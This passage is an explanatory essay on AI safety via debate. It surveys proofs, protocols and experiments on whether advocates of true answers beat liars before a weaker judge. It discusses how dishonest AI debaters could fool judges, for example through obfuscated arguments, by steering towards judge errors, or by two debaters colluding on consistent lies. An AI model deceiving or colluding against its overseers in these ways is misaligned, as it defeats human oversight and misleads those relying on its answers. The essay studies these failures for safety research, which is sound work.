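# Whether arguing for the true position confers a structural advantage in debate

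## What would it mean for the true side to have an advantage?

In a debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks one. The judge usually knows less than the advocates, which is the reason for holding the debate. Courts work roughly this way, and so do many ordinary decisions. Suppose a homeowner finds a damp patch high on a wall and asks two builders what caused it. One blames water rising from the ground and wants to inject the wall with a chemical barrier. The other blames a cracked gutter. The homeowner cannot diagnose damp, but she can listen to both builders and question them.

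If the gutter is the cause, the builder who blames it seems to have the easier job. He can tell her to go outside the next time it rains and look up. His rival then has to explain away the drip and explain how water from the ground surfaced two metres above it, and each explanation gives the first builder something new to attack. Philosophers, and more recently computer scientists, have suspected that advocates of true answers have a systematic edge, or truth advantage, because their answers are true. It is just as easy to find reasons to suspect the opposite. Rising damp may be the simpler explanation, the builder who defends it may be the better talker, and she may have to wait a month for rain before she can check the gutter.

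### Lying and refuting lies

The question has become more important in practice because of artificial intelligence. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for people to assess directly. Developers often train AI systems on human ratings of their output, but the ratings mislead when the rater cannot see what is wrong with it. In the proposed method, two systems are given a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater gains what the other loses, so neither has any reason to help the other.

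Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge never hears a full comparison of beaches and summer temperatures, because each debater picks the reply that most weakens the other's case. The debate therefore follows a single line through a very large number of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues argued that one line chosen by strong opponents is evidence about all the others. An amateur Go player can similarly judge two professionals by watching them play and seeing who wins.

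The scheme rests on what its proposers called their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treated it as an empirical matter that could hold in one setting and fail in another. If it holds, they hoped, both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium of the game, and training will lead them to one. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. For example, two builders who both blame the gutter are in equilibrium if either would lose the job by blaming rising damp instead. The rules allow both debaters to tell the truth, since they choose their own answers and may choose the same one.

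However, an equilibrium doesn't guarantee honesty. If homeowners generally find rising damp more convincing, both builders will settle on rising damp, and neither will gain by mentioning the gutter.

### Older versions of the claim

Aristotle, in *Rhetoric*, held that true and just things naturally tend to prevail over their opposites, so if judges decide wrongly, the speakers are to blame. He wanted speakers to be able to argue either side, partly so they could refute people who argue unfairly. But he thought the true side offers better material, because what is true is "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in." He also admitted that even a speaker with exact knowledge can't instruct some audiences, and must instead argue with them from notions everybody already has.

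The most famous version comes from John Milton's *Areopagitica*, a 1644 attack on the licensing of books, in which he asked, "Who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" A little later he conceded that people influenced by prejudice and custom at first find truth less plausible than many errors. This matters for any debate with a time limit, because a judge who must decide soon may never get past that first impression.

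John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), was much less hopeful about truth's power to win any particular contest. He called it a pleasant falsehood that truth always triumphs over persecution, and listed religious reformers before Luther whom the authorities had put down. He granted truth only a slow advantage. He thought people may extinguish a true opinion many times, but others will usually rediscover it, until it reappears when conditions allow it to survive. Being persecuted is different from losing an argument, but Mill also wrote about argument itself. He thought that the clash of opinions often hardens the partisans and benefits the disinterested bystander, which suits a debate before a judge, whose role is to be such a bystander. He also thought that conflicting doctrines most often share the truth between them. This complicates the whole inquiry, because there is a "true side"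 only where someone has framed the question so that one answer is right.

A modern term for this advantage is "asymmetric weapon", from Scott Alexander's blog essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017). Alexander argued that logical debate is such a weapon because it is stronger in the hands of the good side than of the bad. He called violence and rhetoric symmetric because they work for whoever uses them best, so a side that relies on them wins only by coincidence. In his account, debate has this advantage only when the participants are charitable and intelligent, have chosen to talk to each other, and have no audience cheering them on. Even then, he wrote, truth is a weak signal that builds up over many conversations. A judged debate breaks several of these conditions because the debaters want to win and are performing for the judge. Alexander later voiced doubts himself. Ravid's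 *Asymmetric Weapons* (2021) repeats Davis Kingsley's warning that a weapon can also be asymmetric in the wrong direction.

### Four claims under one name

Aristotle was writing about how easy a case is to make, Milton about who wins, and Mill about what happens over centuries. The idea that truth has the advantage covers at least four distinct claims, and good evidence for one can be nearly worthless for another.

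The best-play claim is that the true side can always win if it argues as well as possible, whatever its opponent does. An advocate with a winning strategy may still lose by arguing badly, just as a chess player can lose a won position. Given exact rules for the judge and the debaters, a proof can settle the claim, and a single question on which a perfect liar wins would refute it. Irving and colleagues proved it for an idealised judge. Later theorists encountered a problem that *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes as a major obstacle, which is that a debater can easily produce a dishonest argument that the opponent has no efficient way to refute.

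The win-rate claim is that the true side wins more often than the false side in actual debates, with existing debaters and judges. Only experiments can test it. A researcher takes questions with known answers, hides the answers from the judge, assigns the sides and counts the verdicts. The count can mislead if the judge leaned towards the right answer beforehand, or if the order of speaking favours one side. Order mattered in a small game that Irving and colleagues ran, in which two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier acting as judge. In one version, the honest program won 81.5% of the time when the liar moved first and 67.4% when the honest program did. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias with language models. When debaters spoke in turn,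 the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of six pairings. The kind of judge probably matters too, based on the experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

The incentive claim is that, on a given question, an advocate would do better with the judge by arguing the true answer than by arguing the false one. This claim matters most for AI training, since training pushes a system towards whatever scores higher. Testing it requires the same advocate to argue both sides, and a high rate of correct verdicts is not enough. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) shows why with a deliberately silly procedure in which an adviser picks an answer and the judge always believes it. The AI model tested chose the correct answer to school mathematics problems over 90% of the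 time, so the judge would nearly always be right, even though the model would have lost nothing by lying.

Finally, the growth claim is that the true side's advantage grows as debaters become more skilful. To test it, a researcher keeps the questions and the judge fixed, varies the debaters' skill and measures how the advantage changes. If the true side won 70% of debates between novices and 55% of debates between experts, the win-rate claim would hold in both cases, but the growth claim would be false. Anyone who hopes to use debate on systems more capable than today's needs the growth claim to be true, but experiments can test it only at skill levels that already exist.

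If the best-play claim holds, the true side can always win with perfect play, so its win rate must approach 100% as both debaters approach perfection. The win rate could still fall for a long stretch before then. Where the claim fails, more skill may just make a debater better at lying.

### True answers, true statements and sincere advocates

The word "lie" in the 2018 claim conflates three things: the answer an advocate defends, the statements the advocate makes along the way, and what the advocate believes. The builder who blames rising damp may believe it, in which case he is mistaken, not lying. His supporting statements may also all be true: the house is old, it has no barrier against ground water, and the neighbours had the same trouble. The builder who blames the gutter may do so because he sells gutters and be right by luck, and he may say something false about the neighbours. He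 is still the true side, which means the advocate with the correct answer, whatever that advocate believes.

In the pixel game, neither program could misreport a pixel, so the liar had to argue for a wrong digit using only true information and could choose only which pixels to show. With six pixels revealed in all, the liar fooled the judge on about 11% of images when it had to commit to a particular wrong digit in advance, and on about 26% when it did not. The same judge misread about 41% when shown six random pixels with no debate. Passing off a 5 as an 8 was particularly easy. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that let players reveal only lit pixels, so the honest program could not point to the dark gap where an 8 would have had a stroke. The rules on what players may state can determine how large an advantage the true side has.

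The effect of belief is harder to isolate. Carro and colleagues tried with 145 moral and opinion questions that have no agreed correct answer. They recorded which answer each of four language models gave consistently, then had the models argue for and against those answers before a weaker model acting as judge. All four were more persuasive when defending their stated beliefs. The researchers took this as support for the 2018 claim, but the support is indirect, because an advantage for sincerity helps the truth only when the debaters' beliefs are accurate. The debaters may also have done better on their own side because the judge already shared their opinions. It picked the same answer to a question in roughly 85% of repeated debates, whichever models were arguing. When a separate AI grader compared single arguments, it rated those against a model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant, which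 is hard to reconcile with the idea that insincerity makes arguments worse.

### Putting a number on the incentive

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave the incentive claim a measure, the agent score difference:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after an advocate argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the advocate argues for that one instead. In their example, p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6. The natural logarithms are about −0.22 and −0.51, so the difference is about 0.29. A positive difference means the advocate does better by arguing for the true answer, zero means it has no reason to prefer either answer, and a negative difference means it does better by lying.

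The two probabilities in the example can add up to 1.4 because they come from separate runs with separate conversations. The gap between runs is easiest to see in consultancy, where a single advocate argues to the judge without an opponent. A persuasive consultant can convince the judge of either answer. Mill would have expected this, since he thought few mental gifts were rarer than the ability to judge well between two sides when only one has an advocate. In a debate, however, if two equally skilled debaters speak simultaneously, swapping their sides leaves the judge with the same arguments to read, so p(false) is 1 − p(true). Then log p(true) − log p(false) is the log-odds of the true answer, the logarithm of the probability for it divided by the probability against it. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8, this is log 0.8 − log 0.2, or about 1.39.

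In practice, the measure relies on AI models instructed to argue falsely, and they may do so less skilfully than a system with its own reasons to deceive. It also needs a baseline. Suppose the homeowner already gives the gutter a probability of 0.7 before she calls anyone. An advocate scored only on agreement with her would gain log 0.7 − log 0.3, about 0.85, by siding with the truth. Now suppose one builder visits alone. He can raise her confidence in the gutter to 0.8 if he blames it, or her confidence in rising damp to 0.6 if he blames that. The difference is again 0.29, which is still positive, but listening to him has cut the reward for honesty to about a third of what it was under her own guess.

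## What do the complexity proofs establish?

The case that the true side has an advantage is strongest for the best-play claim. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast computer program that makes no mistakes, and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. Under those conditions, the true side can win every debate on a very wide range of questions, including many that the judge has no known way of answering alone. They described that range using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory they take to solve.

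### P, NP and PSPACE

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. For an input of length n, this means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Sorting a list is in P. Testing every combination of n switches takes 2ⁿ steps, which isn't polynomial. There are about a million combinations for 20 switches and about a trillion for 40.

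NP is the class of problems where a correct "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if the evidence is hard to find. A post on the blog Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. But checking a proposed list of 300 names takes only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair.

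PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because memory can be reused, a small amount can support an extremely long computation. PSPACE contains all of P and NP, since a program looking for the 300 friends can try one group at a time and erase each failure. It also contains problems where a "yes" has no obvious short evidence, such as whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limit on the number of turns. Pointing to a winning first move proves little, because the move wins only if the player has an answer to every reply, and to every reply after that.

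Complexity theorists widely suspect that all three classes are different, but P versus NP was still open in December 2026. If the three were the same, a judge could in principle answer all of these questions without debaters.

### Settling a game by playing it

Suppose five stones lie on a table. Two players take turns removing one or two stones, and whoever takes the last stone wins. In a debate, Alice claims that the player who moves first can force a win, and Bob denies it. They settle it by playing, with Alice moving first. The judge checks that each move is legal and notes who takes the last stone.

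Alice is right, and she can win by taking two stones, which leaves three. If Bob takes one, she takes the remaining two, and if he takes two, she takes the last one. The judge doesn't need to know why two was the right opening, or think about any game other than the one being played.

The game can go eight ways, and the judge sees one of them. That game is informative only because both players chose their moves to win. A tally of all eight possible games wouldn't have helped, because each player takes the last stone in four of them.

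With six stones instead of five, Alice still says that the first player can force a win, but she is now wrong, and Bob can beat her whatever she does. If she takes one stone, he takes two, and if she takes two, he takes one, so she faces three stones on her next turn. He then does the same again and takes the last stone. The rules, the judge and Alice's answer are the same as before, and she loses because that answer is now false.

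The true side still has to play well. With five stones, Alice would lose if she opened by taking one, because Bob could take one and leave her with three. The judge would see a legal game that Bob won and rule for the wrong side.

### From games to PSPACE

In the proof by Irving and colleagues, the judge is a polynomial-time program H, which reads the question q and the debaters' statements and outputs true or false. If H has to answer alone, it can handle only problems in P. If Alice makes one statement x, she can win whenever

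∃x H(q, x)

which means that there is some x for which H outputs true. This gives NP, with x as the list of 300 friends. If Bob then gets a reply y, Alice can force a win whenever

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

which means that she has a statement x that survives every reply y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Once the number of turns can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, formulas of this kind cover every problem in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues took that last step from a textbook theorem, and the idea is much older than AI debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* traces it to work by Chandra and colleagues in 1981.

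A short debate can settle a computation with an exponential number of steps if the debaters repeatedly halve the part in dispute. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. She has to split her total, and says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The four is right, so Bob challenges the three. She splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and he challenges the two. She says one is 12 or 13 and the other is 14 or 15. Bob challenges the second claim, Alice picks 15, and the judge finds that 15 is not prime because it is 3 × 5.

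Alice's numbers have to add up at every stage, so if her total is false, at least one part is also false, and Bob can attack it. If her total is true, she can give true parts each time, and he has nothing to attack. The judge only has to add up the parts and test one number at the end. Doubling the range adds one round, so 40 rounds are enough for about a trillion numbers.

The same method works on any long computation with a fixed outcome. Alice states what is in the computer's memory at the end and at the halfway point. Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Alice must be able to write out the memory's contents in a statement of reasonable length, so the method needs the memory to be polynomial, but it can handle an exponential running time.

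### The image test of 2018

Irving and colleagues tested the idea in their pixel game about handwritten digits, using a judge trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. The debaters were not trained. Before each move they searched 10,000 possible continuations with full access to the judge, so they played fairly close to optimally.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest program's wins, liar free to change its story | Honest program's wins, liar committed to one digit |
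|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the committed version, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits, and the liar won the image if any of the nine lies succeeded. Commitment helped the honest program because it knew from the start which lie it had to refute. Without commitment and with four pixels, the honest program won 51.0% of the time when it moved first.

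Debate clearly helped this weak judge, but the honest program sometimes lost even when the liar had to commit, whereas with a perfect judge it would have won every time. Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, with each debater allowed to reveal one pixel. A liar who calls a cat's green eye a blade of grass, for example, has to explain why there is no green above or below it. They found that lying was extremely difficult once players knew the game, but they played it only informally and reported no counts.

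### How little the judge has to read

In a PSPACE debate the judge may still have to read a polynomial amount of text, which could be far more than a person has time for. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much of it the judge really needs. They defined the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function f, written DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits that a judge can read while the true side can still always win. The count includes bits of the input as well as bits of the transcript. Their main result, from February 2026, is

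PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }

Here n is the length of the input in bits, and O(log n) means at most a fixed multiple of log n. The "/poly" means that the computer solving the problem also gets a hint of polynomial length, which can depend on n but not on the particular input. Apart from the hint, PSPACE/poly is the same as PSPACE. So if a debate with a polynomial-time judge can decide a problem, a debate whose judge reads only O(log n) bits can decide it too.

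The proof uses a technique called cross-examination. After the ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step the judge would have taken to reach a verdict. In this model the judge's reasoning is a circuit, a network of gates that each take in two bits and put out one. Bob then either accepts Alice's account or gives the number of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's number and three bits from Alice's account, which are that gate's two inputs and its output. If the circuit has m gates, Bob's number takes log₂ m bits, so the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits in total. For a circuit of a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

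If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. Each bit the judge reads can send it to one of two places next, so a judge that reads ℓ bits can consult fewer than 2^ℓ different places across all possible debates. Those places must include all n bits of the input, so 2^ℓ must exceed n.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That figure is closer to a minimum than to a general rule, because by their own formula a judge whose circuit has n² gates would read about 43 bits. Both numbers are tiny compared with a million.

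Computer scientists had known for decades that a judge can skip most of a debate. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved that a judge who tosses about log n coins to choose which passages to read, and then reads a fixed number of bits however long the debate is, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. This looks better than reading log n bits, but the fixed number doesn't count the input, which the judge may read in full, and the judge has a small chance of error.

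Only the judge does less work. Alice may have to write an enormous amount, and both debaters still have unlimited computing power. Cross-examination also requires everyone to have the judge's circuit diagram, which nobody has for a human judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open the case of judges whose workings the debaters can't inspect, such as large language models.

### What the proofs assume

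These results depend on the judge being right about the last small question, and a single mistake there can reverse the outcome. Suppose the judge of the five-stone game wrongly gives Bob the win whenever the moves are two, one, two. Alice opens with two as before, and Bob takes one. If she then takes the last two stones, the judge gives Bob the win. If she takes one, Bob takes the last stone and wins. She also loses if she opens with one. The judge is right about seven of the eight possible games, yet Bob can always win with a false answer. A skilled liar will steer towards the judge's mistakes, so a judge who is usually right in ordinary cases may do much worse in a debate.

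The debaters must also be able to find the best moves, which real debaters with limited computing power often can't. When Alice wins one game of stones, the judge learns something about the other seven only if Bob was skilled enough to choose the replies most dangerous to her. In a debate about a vast computation, the judge has to accept most of Alice's claims simply because Bob did not challenge them.

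The question has to break down into checks that the judge can make. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if neither debater can show the coin. Halving works for a simulation in which each step determines the next, but it can fail if every step includes random noise. Alice can then choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely, and Bob has no single false step to point to. Fixing the random numbers in advance makes the proof work again, but Irving and colleagues thought that practical systems probably couldn't learn to play that version of the game.

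### What if every argument has a convincing answer?

Unlike the stones game, which ends when the stones run out, an ordinary argument has no natural end, and a skilled liar may always have something else to say. The AI researcher Abram Demski explored this problem in his online essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, which led to a long exchange with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah.

Demski assumed that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that would show the judge what is wrong with it, but he did not assume that the judge is reliable. In one of his examples, an AI system proposes travel routes, and the judge approves any route that the system calls "peaceful" without checking the distance. A judge like this might also accept a dishonest defeater of a good argument. If a liar can always find one, the judge keeps changing its mind and whoever speaks last wins. Honesty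 is then only a weak equilibrium. Two honest debaters will draw, but a debater who switches to lying has an even chance of getting the last word, and so can expect to do equally well.

Demski's remedy was to give a debater one point for defeating the previous statement and deduct two for being defeated. A debater caught in a lie would then rather concede than lie again.

Shah replied that ordinary win-or-lose scoring is enough as long as honest arguments eventually end. Suppose the true answer depends on sub-claims, which depend on smaller sub-claims, down to some that the judge can verify. The honest debater can defend any sub-claim the opponent attacks, and each attack brings the debate closer to one the judge can verify. The honest debater therefore always wins if the debate is long enough.

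This only works if the opponent has to attack a particular sub-claim. Demski imagined a debater who argues that 2 + 2 = 5. When asked which step of the correct argument is wrong, the debater replies that he doesn't know, but that his own argument shows one of the steps must be wrong. Shah suggested making the debaters explore both arguments, which would take twice as much work.

Demski and Shah ended up agreeing about the worst case. If every argument, including every honest one, has a convincing answer, nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty, and Shah argued that no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. He also noted that Demski's rule could backfire, since a debater who expects a dishonest reply may let a lie pass to avoid losing two points. Demski conceded that he had little argument left for his scoring rule. He still hoped that convincing lies, even if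 they always exist, are harder to find than honest answers, so that debaters in training might settle into honesty before discovering such lies. He admitted that it would be hard to become confident of this.

None of this undermines the PSPACE theorem, because its judge carries out the final check correctly whatever the debaters say. But anyone who uses debate with human judges needs some reason to think the judges' opinions will settle. Irving and colleagues suggested asking judges what they think after each statement. If the judges are still changing sides at the end, the debate isn't working, but even if they have stopped, they may still have settled on the wrong answer.

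### Can debaters learn the winning strategy?

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) objects to the PSPACE model itself. It argues that no physical computer is likely to solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone those of PSPACE. Where an AI system seems to do so, as AlphaFold does when it predicts the shapes of proteins, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. On this view, an AI system's edge over its judge comes mostly from what it has learned, so a theory of debate should be about learning. Even where the true side has a winning strategy, a system in training may never find it.

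Lechner and colleagues model debate as a series of questions. For each question, a debater proposes an answer, and both debaters argue and then hear the judge's verdict. The debaters don't know the judge's rule at the start, and nobody tells them the true answers. They do well if they propose few wrong answers. The researchers construct a case in which opposed debaters can keep giving wrong answers half of the time, even though each plays well by a standard measure. Debaters who cooperate in the same case make at most one mistake.

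They also found that a judge's errors can do more damage than errors in the feedback learners usually get. In standard models of learning from labelled examples, a learner's error rate can eventually fall to about the labels' error rate. In some of their debate problems, each misjudged round leads to several wrong answers, and harder problems make this worse, so the learner's error rate may never fall to the judge's.

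Irving and colleagues had conceded part of this in 2018, when they called their complexity arguments "analogies only" and did not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They wanted to show that a weak judge need not limit what AI systems can learn. The halving argument also works one question at a time, so it applies to the easier cases that a system can solve, provided the debaters can also answer the intermediate questions.

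The result about cooperation is hard to apply in training. The cooperating debaters share the goal of making few mistakes, but a trainer can't reward them for that without knowing which answers are mistaken, which is what the debate is meant to find out. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but worried that the two could then agree on a consistent set of lies.

It is harder to say how difficult the winning strategy is to find. Chen and colleagues, and later Buzaglo and colleagues, found efficient methods for making the debaters' average play approach an equilibrium. But Lechner and colleagues point out that both groups assume the equilibrium answer is correct, and that their debaters never have to learn how the judge decides. Real debaters would have to learn this from the judge's verdicts, including the wrong ones.

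## Does the advantage survive when debaters have limited computing power?

In the PSPACE proof, the true side can always point to a false sub-claim because both debaters have unlimited computing power. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong but have no practical way to find the error.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people debated physics problems. Under the rules, each debater broke an argument into sub-claims, and the debate then moved on to one of them. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater could locate. They called this an obfuscated argument.

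Suppose Alice argues that a certain 600-digit number is prime, and Bob argues that it isn't. The number is the product of two 300-digit primes, and both debaters know it isn't prime because fast tests can show this without finding the factors. If a number isn't prime, it has a factor between 2 and its square root, so Alice splits that range in two and claims that neither half contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but Bob would have to find the factor to know which, and nobody has a practical method for numbers this large. If he guesses, Alice splits the half he chose and he has to guess again. After about a thousand rounds, they reach a single number. The judge divides by it, almost certainly finds a remainder, and rules for Alice.

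An all-powerful Bob could factor the number, so the PSPACE theorem still stands. Barnes and Christiano also doubted that this example would defeat a real debate, because Bob might be able to explain to the judge why he can't find the factor. The physics arguments worried them more. To build one, the dishonest debater repeatedly picks a sub-claim that would support the wrong answer, sounds like something an honest debater might say, and has about an even chance of being true. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove whatever the case needs. An honest expert can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest expert can say the same about a correct argument. In both cases, whichever step the judge checks will probably be right. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust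 an argument only if random checking would expose a flaw in it, either because the argument is short or because only many errors could make it wrong.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by applying cross-examination to the whole argument. Alice writes out every step, and the judge checks only the one that Bob disputes. If the argument has T steps, the true side's work grows roughly as T log T, so it is manageable as long as T is. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is, and the true side wins even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The paper presents this as a formal version of the hope that debates can make telling the truth easier than lying.

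In the prime-number debate, Alice would now have to write a line for every possible factor, or about 10³⁰⁰ lines, so she couldn't produce her argument. If Bob had to make his own case, he could write out every step of the fast test.

People don't always answer the same question the same way, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the method to judgements that vary at random. In their example, a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn must leave out those with clear methodological flaws. When Alice leaves a study out, she states the probability that a person would see such a flaw in it, say 3/4. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

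This version requires that small changes in how the raters answer have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If their chance of saying yes to any question shifts by at most δ, the chance of reaching the final conclusion must shift by less than K × δ, where K is a fixed number. The number of human judgements grows as K², and even for K = 1 the published protocol collects about 20 million answers to the disputed question. The theorem guarantees only that this number won't grow with the length of the argument, and a practical version might need far fewer.

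The method covers far fewer questions than PSPACE. It works only where a person with enough patience could have read the entire argument and found it correct. A PSPACE debate can also settle computations too long for anyone to write out. Barnes and Christiano had put a similar limit on debaters with realistic computing power, a class called MA, which is like NP except that the checker may use randomness.

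### Making the doubter name his odds

The 2023 rules demand a lot of work in a debate over a large piece of software, because the AI system that wrote the code would have to document how and why every part of it works. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol meant to let the debaters focus on one part again without bringing back obfuscated arguments. Alice, the prover, makes the argument. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true, without ever having to find a flaw.

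1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes. Alice receives a small payment, which is larger on average the more Bob's estimate agrees with her.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including for every combination of them.
4. These imply a new probability for the claim that Alice split. If it differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses by the same measure.
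5. Alice chooses one sub-claim, and they repeat the process on it for higher stakes.
6. At the last level, the human judge decides the sub-claim, and this verdict takes the place of Bob's new estimate.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and that neither debater knows which one. Bob can say that the main claim is false, that exactly one of the ten sub-claims is false, and that each therefore has a 90% chance of being true. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. If she picks a sub-claim and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when it is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. To gain on average, she would have to know more than Bob about where the flaw is.

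But Bob can misuse the same reply. Suppose the claim and all ten sub-claims are true, and Bob again insists that exactly one sub-claim is false. Alice knows he is wrong, but whichever sub-claim she picks, his estimate is only 0.1 too low. She can therefore win only a tenth of what he should have lost for being completely wrong about the main claim. If he does this at four levels in a row, his error shrinks to 1/10,000 of its original size.

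To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require Alice's arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing when each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its sub-claims has ρ = 10, because ten separate 10% chances of error can add up to certainty that the argument fails. An argument with more evidence than it needs has a much lower ρ. The original theorem contained an error because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later became co-authors found the error, and the July 2026 version of the paper corrects it.

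If Alice is right and can split every claim stably into sub-claims she knows how to answer, her expected reward in a debate with d levels is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful Bob is. If she sometimes lies, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. An Alice who is right 80% of the time would get at most about 80% as much, so she does best by being right.

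This protection against lies holds only on average, so the payments may still reward a wrong answer on any single question. Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, so she has to choose hers first and he has to adapt, which game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. Without stability, debaters still don't gain by making wrong arguments, but they may not gain by making correct ones either.

The bound on Bob's work is modest compared with Alice's work only if she uses few sub-claims at each level, because it grows as 2^(3q) for q sub-claims, a factor of about a billion when q is ten. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. It constructs the strategy by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has in a real debate.

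### What happened in training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested whether AI models could learn prover-estimator debate in practice. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Their debaters were Llama models with one, three or eight billion parameters, far weaker than the leading systems of 2026. Two copies of the same model played prover and estimator, and stronger AI models stood in for the human judge. After each batch of debates, the researchers adjusted the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts. After every fifth batch, they also adjusted the prover to earn more reward.

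Neither debater learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, while the prover's behaviour hardly changed and its average reward was mostly negative. With the larger models, the estimator's errors still fluctuated widely and the prover's reward hovered near zero. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage.

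The theory assumes a well-calibrated estimator, coherent sub-claims, a prover that can find and exploit the estimator's errors, and a reliable judge. Guan and Hou found problems with all four, and the problems made each other worse. Incoherent sub-claims led to noisy verdicts, which left the estimator with little to learn from, so the prover's reward contained little information about what the prover should do differently.

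Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the incentives and the way language models learn, and not just to scale. The experiment can't establish that, since they also list small models and shallow debates among the likely causes. They don't regard the result as a refutation of the theory, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, sets out how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. Two steps in that argument are that the system has become good at the debate game, and that being good at it implies being mostly honest. Guan and Hou's models never became good at the game, so their experiment leaves open what a skilled debater would do.

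### Ninety-nine papers

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol. Both debaters first accept a rule for combining sub-claims, such as "the claim is true if most of these papers support it". Alice then states her answer, and the debate continues as follows.

1. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims and says which are true and which are false. Under the agreed rule, her answers must add up to what she claimed, or she loses at once.
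2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above a limit set in advance, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities that he has calculated to expose errors. Alice then has to defend her answer to it, starting again from step 1.
4. After a fixed number of levels, the human judge decides the sub-claim they have reached. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's, and otherwise Bob wins.

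In the paper's example, Alice is an AI agent that has written a social science study and needs to justify a statistical assumption. There are 99 published papers on it, and the assumption is justified if a majority of them are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do.

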